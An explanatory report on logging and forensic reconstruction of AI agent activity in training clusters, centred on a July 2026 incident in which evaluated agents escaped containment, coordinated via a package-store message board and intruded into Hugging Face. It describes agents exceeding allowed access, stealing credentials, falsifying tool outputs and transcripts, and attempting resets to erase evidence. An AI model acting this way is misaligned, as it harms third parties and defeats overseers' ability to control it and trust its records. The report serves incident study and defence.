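# Provenance Logging and Forensic Reconstruction for AI Agents in Training Infrastructure

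## What a record of agent activity has to answer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. AI developers run thousands of agents on shared computer clusters, some to train the underlying model and others to measure what it can do. Provenance logging means recording, as the agents run, where each file, process and network connection came from and what it later affected. In forensic reconstruction, investigators use the surviving records to try to establish what the agents did, usually after something has gone wrong.

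The work became urgent in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service since 12 May, about two months before the intrusion.

### The layout of a training cluster

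Much agent training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program called the learner adjusts the model's weights (its learned parameters) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt at one task is a rollout. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the production system of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In that system, evaluation follows nearly the same path as training, except that the scores are used to measure the model and not to update its weights.

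*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a single rollout through Amazon's equivalent. A worker program picks up a coding task and acquires a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's code runs, with the task's repository and software already in place. The worker sends the conversation so far to a model server, receives the agent's next command, runs it in the sandbox on a separate machine, and adds the output to the conversation. It repeats these steps until the agent stops. The system then extracts the agent's changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. Finally, it releases both sandboxes and passes the score to the learner.

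Several shared services support that path. A scheduler picks a machine for each new sandbox. DeepSeek's version filters out unhealthy machines, samples a few of the rest at random and picks the least busy. An API server relays every request between the trusted machines that run the training code and the sandboxes that run whatever the model wrote, and is the only permitted route between them. An internal package store lets agents install software in their sandboxes without open internet access. Graders can also be services. *Relax* (2026) describes a training system in which a second language model acts as judge and runs independently of the training loop. From time to time the learner saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at one point in training. It also supplies the model servers with newer weights.

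One unit of DeepSeek's system, about 160 machines, serves roughly 3 million sandboxes a day and has supported more than 380,000 at once. A single job may request 32,000. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs.

### One action in three records

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps for later examination. A transcript, which engineers often call a trajectory, is the record of one agent run, with its prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A provenance graph has nodes for things such as processes, files and connections, and edges that show which affected which, and when.

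In a hypothetical case, an agent in rollout 4127 needs a data file that is missing from its sandbox. On Tuesday it uploads a short text file to the package store asking whether anyone has the data. On Wednesday an agent in rollout 9310, working on an unrelated task, comes across the note and downloads it.

| Record | What it contains about the upload | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log of the package store | Tuesday 14:02:07, account "reader", upload of note.txt, accepted | Which of the many rollouts using "reader" sent the file, and why |
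| Transcript of rollout 4127 | The agent's reasoning that another agent may have the data, the upload command, the reply "created" | What the command did beyond its printed output, and who read the note later |
| Provenance graph across both sandboxes and the store | An edge from the upload process to note.txt on Tuesday, and one from note.txt to a process in rollout 9310 on Wednesday | What either agent was trying to do |

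*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the graph formally. An event is a tuple ⟨subject, object, time, operation⟩, and the graph is the collection of all subjects, objects and events. For two events e₁ = (u₁, v₁, t₁) and e₂ = (u₂, v₂, t₂), with each edge pointing the way data or control flows, e₂ depends causally on e₁ if v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂. In the example, v₁ and u₂ are both note.txt, and Tuesday precedes Wednesday, so the download depends on the upload. Backward tracing follows such links from an event to its possible causes, and forward tracing follows them to its possible effects.

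The definition establishes only a possible connection. Li and colleagues warn that two events can satisfy it even when no data or control passes between them. The agent in rollout 9310 may have downloaded the note along with forty other files and ignored it. The graph narrows the search, and an investigator can then check the transcript of rollout 9310 to see whether the note made any difference.

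### Why debugging logs fall short

Training systems already record a good deal, mostly for use in training. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), every model call passes through a proxy that stores the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and the probability the model gave to each. The model gateway in *SAIL* (2026) also keeps the token-level information that the learner needs. These records preserve the model's output closely but contain little about what a command did once it started running. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commercial monitoring tools for agents add tool calls, token counts and response times. The paper also points out that when no human operator is watching, the only account of an agent's reasoning is the one the infrastructure captured.

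An earlier case of misbehaviour in training was discovered through a different kind of record. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent on Alibaba's cloud, describes how a firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring with no clear pattern in time. The researchers then matched the firewall's timestamps against system telemetry and the training traces, each kept for a separate purpose. They found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, some of it to mine cryptocurrency. Matching by time worked there because the same coincidence recurred across runs. On a cluster with 380,000 live sandboxes, a single timestamp is not enough to identify which one was responsible.

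Runs are also short. Huang and colleagues put the median life of a sandbox at 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for small virtual machines, and anything stored only inside a sandbox can disappear with it. The DeepSeek scheduler keeps no record of what sandboxes executed, and the component that monitors the machines can rebuild its state after a restart by querying them again. This design is sensible for a service that has to survive restarts, but without a separate log, an investigator in August could not determine which sandboxes shared a machine in June.

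Identity is another weak point. OpenAI acknowledges in its August 2026 technical report that it had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package store, so the account name on an upload did not identify which workload made it. Amazon's system now requires a separate token for each sandbox, after a check in which an unrelated program ran commands in other sandboxes. But Yan and colleagues list past use as unprotected because the system keeps no log of requests, and nobody can work out from the token who entered a sandbox earlier.

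A record also has to cover what earlier runs leave behind. Rollouts are meant to be isolated, but reuse saves resources, and systems deliberately allow some of it. DeepSeek runs short tasks in standing containers that it cleans on a best-effort basis between users. Amazon's option for reusing grading sandboxes restores only the state that it recorded at the start. Shared services last even longer. In July 2026, agents running one OpenAI model found and used access material that earlier runs with another model had left in the package store's cache. Debugging logs usually cover only the job whose failure an engineer wants to explain, so they miss causes that lie in someone else's job days earlier.

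### Six questions

An investigator has six questions to put to the records.

1. Which agent acted? "Agent" can mean a model, a checkpoint, a rollout or an account, and a useful answer often needs all of them. A rollout that crashes and restarts may leave traces under several sessions. The weights can change too. In *Orchard* (2026), the system starts generating the next batch of rollouts while the learner is still updating on the last one, and DeepSeek's rollouts can pause and resume across updates. One transcript may therefore contain the output of more than one version of the model, which means that someone has to record the version with each model call.

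2. What did it do? The command an agent wrote and the effect of that command are separate facts. An August build of Amazon's system could report a failed command as successful, and Yan and colleagues say their records do not establish how often it did. A transcript from that period could contain a false success that no agent invented.

3. When? Order decides who could have influenced whom. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had to estimate them.

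4. What caused it? Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors such as training data and standing instructions, contextual factors such as the task, the tools and the material the agent came across, and cognitive errors in how the agent understood its situation or chose what to do. A provenance graph is mostly good for the contextual kind. It can lead back to the note in the package store, though not to the training that made the agent inclined to act on it.

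5. What did it affect? Files, outside systems and other agents are the obvious candidates. In training, the model itself belongs on the list, because a grader that rewards misconduct makes it more likely in later checkpoints. OpenAI found examples of this in the training history of the model behind most of the July activity.

6. What reasoning accompanied it? "Accompanied" is the careful word. An agent's written reasoning is evidence about why it acted and can be very good evidence, but Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which models that trainers had penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it. Innocent text beside a harmful action settles little.

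### Patient intruders as a precedent

Computer security has long faced a version of this problem. An advanced persistent threat is an intruder who enters a network quietly and stays hidden, often for months. Dwell time is the time between the start of the intrusion and its discovery. The investigator starts from a late symptom and has to work back to the entry point, then forward to everything the intruder touched.

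*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) describes an insider who installs a script that gathers documents and later sends them to another machine. Each step may be permissible, and the theft is visible only in the chain that connects the gathering to the sending. The paper concludes that detecting such an intruder requires understanding the system's execution from the start, and it cautions that a provenance graph built later from ordinary logs is harder to make complete and correct. DARPA, the US military research agency, began a four-year programme on this problem, Transparent Computing, in 2015, and the survey by Li and colleagues covers dozens of systems. No other field has put comparable effort into reconstructing long chains of individually unremarkable steps from machine records, and agents that pass notes through a package store for weeks produce that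 kind of chain.

The analogy with a human intruder is imperfect in several ways, some of which help the lab. A company investigating a human intruder has to infer purpose from file accesses and network connections, whereas the lab owns its agents, has their prompts and can read their reasoning. With a saved checkpoint and the original task, researchers can also repeat a situation many times and change one detail, which is impossible with a human. METR has suggested going further and removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, as The Decoder reported in August 2026.

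Reruns have limits, though. Models usually choose their output partly at random, so a second run will not retrace the first. The execution environment can also change the result. When Yan and colleagues graded 500 unchanged reference solutions under different execution conditions, 15 received different verdicts. Safety measures can make reruns harder too. METR notes that after the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted research access to it. This was prudent containment, but it also made the most informative model for a rerun hard to access.

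Other differences make the lab's task harder. Tracing in the provenance literature starts from a single suspicious point, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July evaluations, and roughly 1,200 of them used the message board. Many intrusion detectors also depend on a baseline of normal behaviour, but training changes a model's behaviour, so last month's baseline may be out of date.

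The most awkward difference is that an agent may find it easier than a human intruder to tamper with the records. An intruder has to break in before reaching any logs, while an agent starts inside with permission to run code. In Amazon's system, the agent has the highest privileges within its own container, which shares an operating-system kernel with other containers. If it escapes, it may be able to reach the logging system. Part of the evidence is also text that the agent produced, and METR found agents in the July incident working on ways to falsify their own transcripts.

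### Live monitoring and later reconstruction

Live monitoring is meant to catch misconduct in time to stop it. Since the incident, OpenAI has run automated monitors over agents' reasoning and actions, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. On-call staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Reconstruction has no such deadline. OpenAI's retrospective reviews covered millions of rollouts, and the reviewers already knew what to look for.

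Monitoring and reconstruction use much of the same data but have different requirements. A monitor needs data quickly and can tolerate gaps, as long as something still triggers an alarm. Once it has classified a rollout as harmless, it no longer needs the record. Reconstruction can wait hours for a query to finish, but it depends on records that nobody had a reason to keep at the time. For example, the first entry on OpenAI's message board, on 12 May, was a request for a missing file.

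## The July 2026 OpenAI incident as seen through its records

Two accounts of the incident, both published on 26 August 2026, draw on OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and ends with a table of events timed to the minute. METR, working with the AI safety group Redwood Research, focused on what the agents did, wrote and reasoned during one week in July. The accounts are only partly independent because OpenAI drew on METR's findings, though METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so the history of the spring depends on OpenAI's report alone.

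### From the first file to the discovery

The agents in July were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that OpenAI has never seen a model solve, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

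| Date (UTC) | What agents did | What staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known file to the package store | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | An alert; responders advised that the run could continue |
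| 4 July | Overloaded the package store until it became unavailable | Responders opened an incident on 5 July and had a rebuilt store running on 6 July |
| 8 July | Started a new message board on the rebuilt store | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure (19 July) | An alert on 19 July; a link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

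The dwell time depends on which discovery is counted. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, 69 days after the first message. But an internal team had seen agents using the board after about two weeks, and on day 46 the responders to the June alert recognised that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If that is right, the transcripts of the time already contained enough evidence to trigger an alert.

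Hugging Face, the victim, broke the news of the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The alert of 19 July concerned unusual account activity around the package store and at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found OpenAI's hostname and the same storage account. Neither company could have been confident of the connection from its own logs alone.

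The dates in the table are less certain than they look because they depend on what counts as an event. OpenAI's table puts the first known write to the package store on 20 April, while its narrative begins on 8 May, when an agent wrote a file there as a side effect of trying to reach blocked documents. The two dates can both be right if the narrative starts with a later write, but OpenAI does not describe the April file.

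Agents wrote messages as folder names on the package store. OpenAI lists the first message at 16:01 on 8 July, but METR dates the first one on the main message board to about 23:00 that day. The agent that started this board had been creating test folders for about seven hours before it thought of using a folder name to ask other agents for help, so the 16:01 entry is probably one of its tests. Telling the two apart required the agent's reasoning, because a test folder and a message look the same in a server log.

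### Joining the board to the transcripts

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They based their reconstruction on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

OpenAI made that copy on 20 July. The relevant part of the package store held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had names starting with a prefix that agents had adopted for messages, which put them at the top of the list other agents saw. About 87% of these marked entries were fragments of files, because agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted roughly 63,000 messages and 5,855 files, and decoded 4,489 of the files. METR also checked the remaining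 18.8 million entries with the help of an OpenAI researcher. These entries did not look like messages, but a sample suggested that more than 90% of them came from agents trying to cheat on security tasks.

The investigators then searched the transcripts for the commands that had posted and read a given message. From the matches, they could identify its author and readers and see the reasoning on both sides. Agents chose the names they posted under, and the board did not check who was posting. One agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could use any name. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, it could trace almost any message and found that the names were usually reliable. In one exception, an agent admitted on 13 July that it had accidentally posted as another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by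 the end of the day 19 of them had posted keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

Reading both sides changed the explanation of the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account, investigator Cotra (2026) recalls that she at first assumed the agents wanted to steal answer keys. OpenAI's report still describes the attack in roughly those terms. METR concluded that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI ran no such check. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how this supposed scorer worked.

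The evidence for this ranking of motives is decent but not strong. METR had AI analysts label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. Without the transcripts, the question would hardly have come up, because a log of file accesses would look much the same under either motive.

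### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities involved. It is hard to tell from the selected transcripts alone what the search missed. METR could find out because the board was a second record of the same activity that OpenAI had not filtered by intrusion keywords.

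On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and looked for their authors in the 285 transcripts. It found three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. A sample of 15 is too small for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is statistically compatible with anything from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI therefore repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By then METR had already submitted a long draft based on those transcripts, with a warning that it might be missing important events.

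For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for the message board's path in ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. It returned 1,196 transcripts: 1,074 from the internal research model that drove the incident and 122 from the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. This set overlapped with the first, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. The board's path had also been on the earlier list of search terms, so the choice of keywords cannot fully explain the shortfall. METR does not explain how OpenAI got from that list to only 285 transcripts.

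METR then repeated its test on the larger set. It sampled 100 messages written between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. It told an AI analyst to search every transcript for the action that had produced each message, and to try other methods if that search failed. The analyst traced 93 messages to an exact action. For six, it found the agent, or an agent whose script had probably posted the message, but no matching action. It found neither an agent nor an action for the remaining message.

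The six partial matches reveal gaps in the transcripts. Some messages appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript breaks off. Others date from a period that a container reset had erased. In that case, the agent's later reasoning mentions messages it had apparently written but did not remember sending.

Since 99 of the 100 messages were traced to an agent in the set, METR concludes that these agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Since 93 were traced to an action, it estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of board activity. The exact 95% confidence intervals run from about 94.5% to almost 100% for the agents, and from about 86% to 97% for the actions.

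The improvement from 30% to over 90% was large, but the first figure is a share of messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and the second is a share of all messages on the board. Neither includes communication elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package store, a figure that METR finds plausible but did not investigate closely. Cotra counts three other message boards on the same store and at least two places on the open internet where agents exchanged information. METR's scans suggest that these other channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

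The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the percentages. METR learned only from the fuller set that some agents had succeeded in falsifying tool outputs. Cotra dates that discovery to the second-to-last day. The investigation nearly ended without this finding. In early August, METR had offered to publish based on the smaller set, with its limits clearly stated, and OpenAI at first chose that option because a complete set would take substantially longer to assemble.

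### Estimating when each action happened

Unlike entries on the board, individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so METR inferred the times from clues in the text. Agents often saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that prints the date or received a fresh, dated reply from a web server. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have.

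Between two known times, METR assumed that every step took equally long. If step *a* happened at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*_b, the estimate for a step *i* between them is

*t*ᵢ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*i* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the estimate for step 220, a third of the way between them, is 10:10. If step 205 was a program that ran for 20 minutes, the true time would be closer to 10:23. For steps before the first known time or after the last, METR extrapolated from nearby times if at least four fitted a straight line well. Otherwise, it used the approximate start or end of the run.

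To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds. About 90% of the estimates were within a minute and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the method's error because known times tend to cluster, so the trials come mostly from places where neighbours are close. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times METR had read directly from the transcripts were right to within a few seconds, and the ten it had interpolated were right to within a few minutes. For any single action, a few minutes is probably a safer estimate of the error than the 12-second median.

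METR's timestamps are good enough to establish the broad sequence of an attack that lasted days, but less reliable for working out which agents influenced others, since agents sometimes answered each other within minutes. METR found three agents that seem to have falsified tool outputs before the agent whose announcement made the method popular. They may have discovered the method independently, but METR also acknowledges that its timestamps may be wrong.

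Correct times can also mislead about whether one agent copied another. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later a second agent did the same. METR believes that the second agent had the idea independently, because that agent's reasoning treated the mailbox as a new convention it was about to introduce. A graph of events in order would suggest that it had copied the first agent. The next morning another agent looked at a similar mailbox a few minutes after its creation and wrote in its reasoning that it would follow the new convention. METR could tell imitation from coincidence here because it had the agents' reasoning.

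### Gaps, and whether agents caused them

Containers occasionally reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped the most recent part of its transcript but left its posts on the board. METR first calculated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their running time after finding the board. It judged that figure too high as a measure of lost activity and settled on 3–4%, which fits the result of the message test.

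A loss of 3–4% would matter more if it were not random, and it may not be. Some agents wanted a reset because it would remove incriminating steps from their transcripts. METR saw no sign that any of them had deliberately triggered one by 13 July, although it found weak circumstantial evidence that some resets resulted from agents' experiments with their containers. A successful attempt could have erased its own traces, so finding none in the transcripts is only weak evidence that no attempt succeeded. The board provides better evidence, because agents there put a lot of effort into causing and predicting resets and reported a long series of failures.

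At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, because no agent had mentioned a shared deadline, but it did not have time to read the ends of their transcripts. A scheduler's record of which jobs ended and on whose instruction would presumably have settled this quickly.

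Agents could in principle have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They obtained administrator access to the package store on 13 July and again on 19 July, which could have let them delete or rewrite entries. METR searched its transcripts and found agents that tried to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. It considers a material change unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one. However, it had no transcripts from after 13 July, so it could not check the days when agents had the most power over the board.

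Comparing the transcripts with the copy could in principle reveal deletions, since a message that an agent posted but that is missing from the copy may have been removed. METR built a second list of messages from the transcripts alone. It contained about 110,000 messages, while the copy contained about 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes most of the excess to posts that never went through, for example because they were too long, and some of it to double counting. That is plausible, but it means the list is too rough to rule out deletions.

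The older board is different because OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July and preserved its storage before switching to a fresh one. This is presumably how OpenAI can still date a file from April to the minute. No outside investigator has published an analysis of the preserved storage.

### Falsified outputs and OpenAI's assurance

METR found that agents had falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts. It expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because its search missed several cases that it found by other means. The cases it found were small, obvious tests. Agents might have hidden more ambitious falsification completely, but METR argues that this would be a large step up from such tests, and that it would have expected to see some intermediate cases.

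OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Cotra seems to contradict this when she writes that the agents were working on techniques that would affect the same transcripts a human might review, and that they "in fact succeeded at affecting our own logs in places".

Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the event. The second explanation would fit METR's findings. Agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but those files were separate from the real transcripts, and METR saw no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in a real transcript. A log that faithfully records an output the agent falsified is intact in this sense, but it still gives readers a false account of what the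 command did.

The second reading seems more likely. METR guesses that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read the same kind of transcript that METR did. OpenAI's assurance is also weaker than it sounds, because hardly anything was reading these transcripts at the time. Its version of ExploitGym had no model checking how an agent obtained the flag, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs. So the two accounts are compatible only if the assurance covers changes to the log but not whether the outputs in it are true. To settle the point, OpenAI would have to disclose which log its monitors read.

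The agents discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning, which made it much easier to detect. METR searched for agents that were also manipulating their written reasoning and found no evidence of it. A possible reason is that, in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens, so three people could read only a tiny part. METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of further agents. The agents used about $400,000 in API credits over the six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits and raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, and wrote well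 over a thousand pages. The investigators could not keep up with that either, and for several of the searches they had no time to take in much of the output.

The mistakes METR did catch were basic ones. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception overlooked the falsified tool outputs, which METR found only when it followed up on the results. The analysts were also poor at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so METR merged the two categories in its charts.

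The analysts' tendency to take the agents' side may be harder to correct. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the plan. METR found no sign that either analyst was lying. But GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

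In the LessWrong discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter argued that this method would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together. Another asked whether METR could have used models from other companies. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but probably not the ordinary errors. METR believes that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in six days without AI. For this reason, some of METR's findings deserve more trust than others. The coverage estimate is fairly solid, because OpenAI's larger replication of the earlier test produced a similar result and METR's separate estimate of reset losses is consistent with it. Claims about motives and teamwork depend much more on the analysts' judgement.

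### One case, with limits set by the company

OpenAI chose the period for METR to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed anything. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

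Several commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms. One argued that the report was not independent because OpenAI could remove material from it and controlled any future access. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back after the first data proved insufficient. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from allowing such investigations. OpenAI's own report is harder to check. Forlini notes that it omits code, real messages and the prompt the agents received, whereas Hugging Face's earlier account included code and evidence from its systems.

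A single case is enough to show that agents can organise for weeks through a service meant for something else, and that a reasonable-looking search can miss two-thirds of the relevant activity. It is not enough to estimate how often agents falsify outputs in general. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified outputs, but these came from agents that had found the message board, often faced impossible tasks, and believed a scorer would read their transcripts. METR's set contained almost none of the many agents that stayed away from the board.

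It is also unclear how well the method would work in other cases. The decisive search worked because nearly all the agents used one path on one service, started their messages with the same two letters and made no effort to hide the board from people. Agents trying to avoid human investigators would presumably be harder to find.

METR's window closed on 13 July, and this choice of dates matters most for the integrity of the records. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents gained control of the machines under the package store and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. No outside investigator has reported on what the agents did with that access, apart from advisers that OpenAI engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

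## Reconstructions by victims and testers in other cases

OpenAI investigated its own agents and could read their prompts and reasoning, but Hugging Face had access to neither. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model powered the system or who was running it. The company had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security telemetry. Several signals picked out by the model, taken together, pointed to an intrusion.

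### What the victim could see

The primary account of the reconstruction is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. A companion page, also titled *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, replays the 17,613 reconstructed actions, which took place between 9 and 13 July and are grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Clusters average just under three actions, so each is closer to a single manoeuvre than to a stage of the attack. Hugging Face also divides the full sequence into nine phases.

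Much of this activity took place outside Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July, when Hugging Face's production logs could have recorded little of what the agents were doing. The security company HiddenLayer describes the other source, logs recovered from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a launchpad. OpenAI's report describes such a launchpad, a customer's application on the cloud service Modal that anyone could reach without logging in. The early part of Hugging Face's timeline therefore depended on records that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI and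 that an agent with full control of the sandbox might have deleted.

Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which built the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from what the company took to be decoys. It estimates that the agents did in hours what would have taken people days. The company first tried commercial models through their providers' interfaces, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Running the model locally also avoided a risk that Hugging Face could not have known about at the time.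 The intruder's operator sells access to hosted models, so a victim that sends its log to a commercial provider may be sending evidence to the party under investigation.

A victim's records are the best evidence of an intrusion's effects. Hugging Face could check its published packages and container images and report that they were clean, which OpenAI's transcripts could not have established. Its records also cover activity that no agent was directing step by step. According to OpenAI, one agent installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. The agent's transcript contains the installation and the results the agent later read, but not most of the checks in between. Victims' logs also usually have exact times, so matching OpenAI's transcripts to Hugging Face's log could have given METR many more fixed points for its time estimates.

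The operator's records are better for establishing identity and motive. OpenAI could assign actions to individual runs and to two different models, and could see agents passing a stolen credential to one another on the message board. Hugging Face saw the same technique used repeatedly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists repeated actions among the signs of an AI attacker in its summary of a post-mortem by Hugging Face's security chief. According to OpenAI's report, agents in separate evaluations reproduced a method that another agent had found, which would explain at least some of the repetition. Some of the supposed decoys may have been just failed attempts by agents working in parallel. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

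Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers behind the reconstruction, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His reason was that every destructive request to the cloud provider was a dry run, which checks whether an action would work without carrying it out. This is good evidence of behavior but weaker evidence of intent, because an intruder trying to learn its permissions quietly would make the same requests.

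OpenAI's records also cover an earlier incident in May, when agents in an unrelated workload used six exposed user tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. To Hugging Face, this would have looked like activity by six customers. OpenAI has found no connection to the July intrusion, and Hugging Face probably could not have investigated the question alone.

### How two investigations became one

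After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's security staff examined a file that agents had stored on an outside platform, which the company calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single user account that agents had been using since 9 July to hold stolen data and tools. On 20 July the staff asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had found there. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face's own investigation had found two of the credentials, the outside account, and the hostname of OpenAI's package store.

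The three matches are not equally strong evidence. A shared credential can be a coincidence if it was public. On 10 July an agent had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where any other intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI says the credential match makes a common incident only "possible". The outside account is similarly weak evidence, because agents got into it with a password or key that was already exposed online. The internal OpenAI hostname is much stronger evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it, and the three matches together left little doubt.

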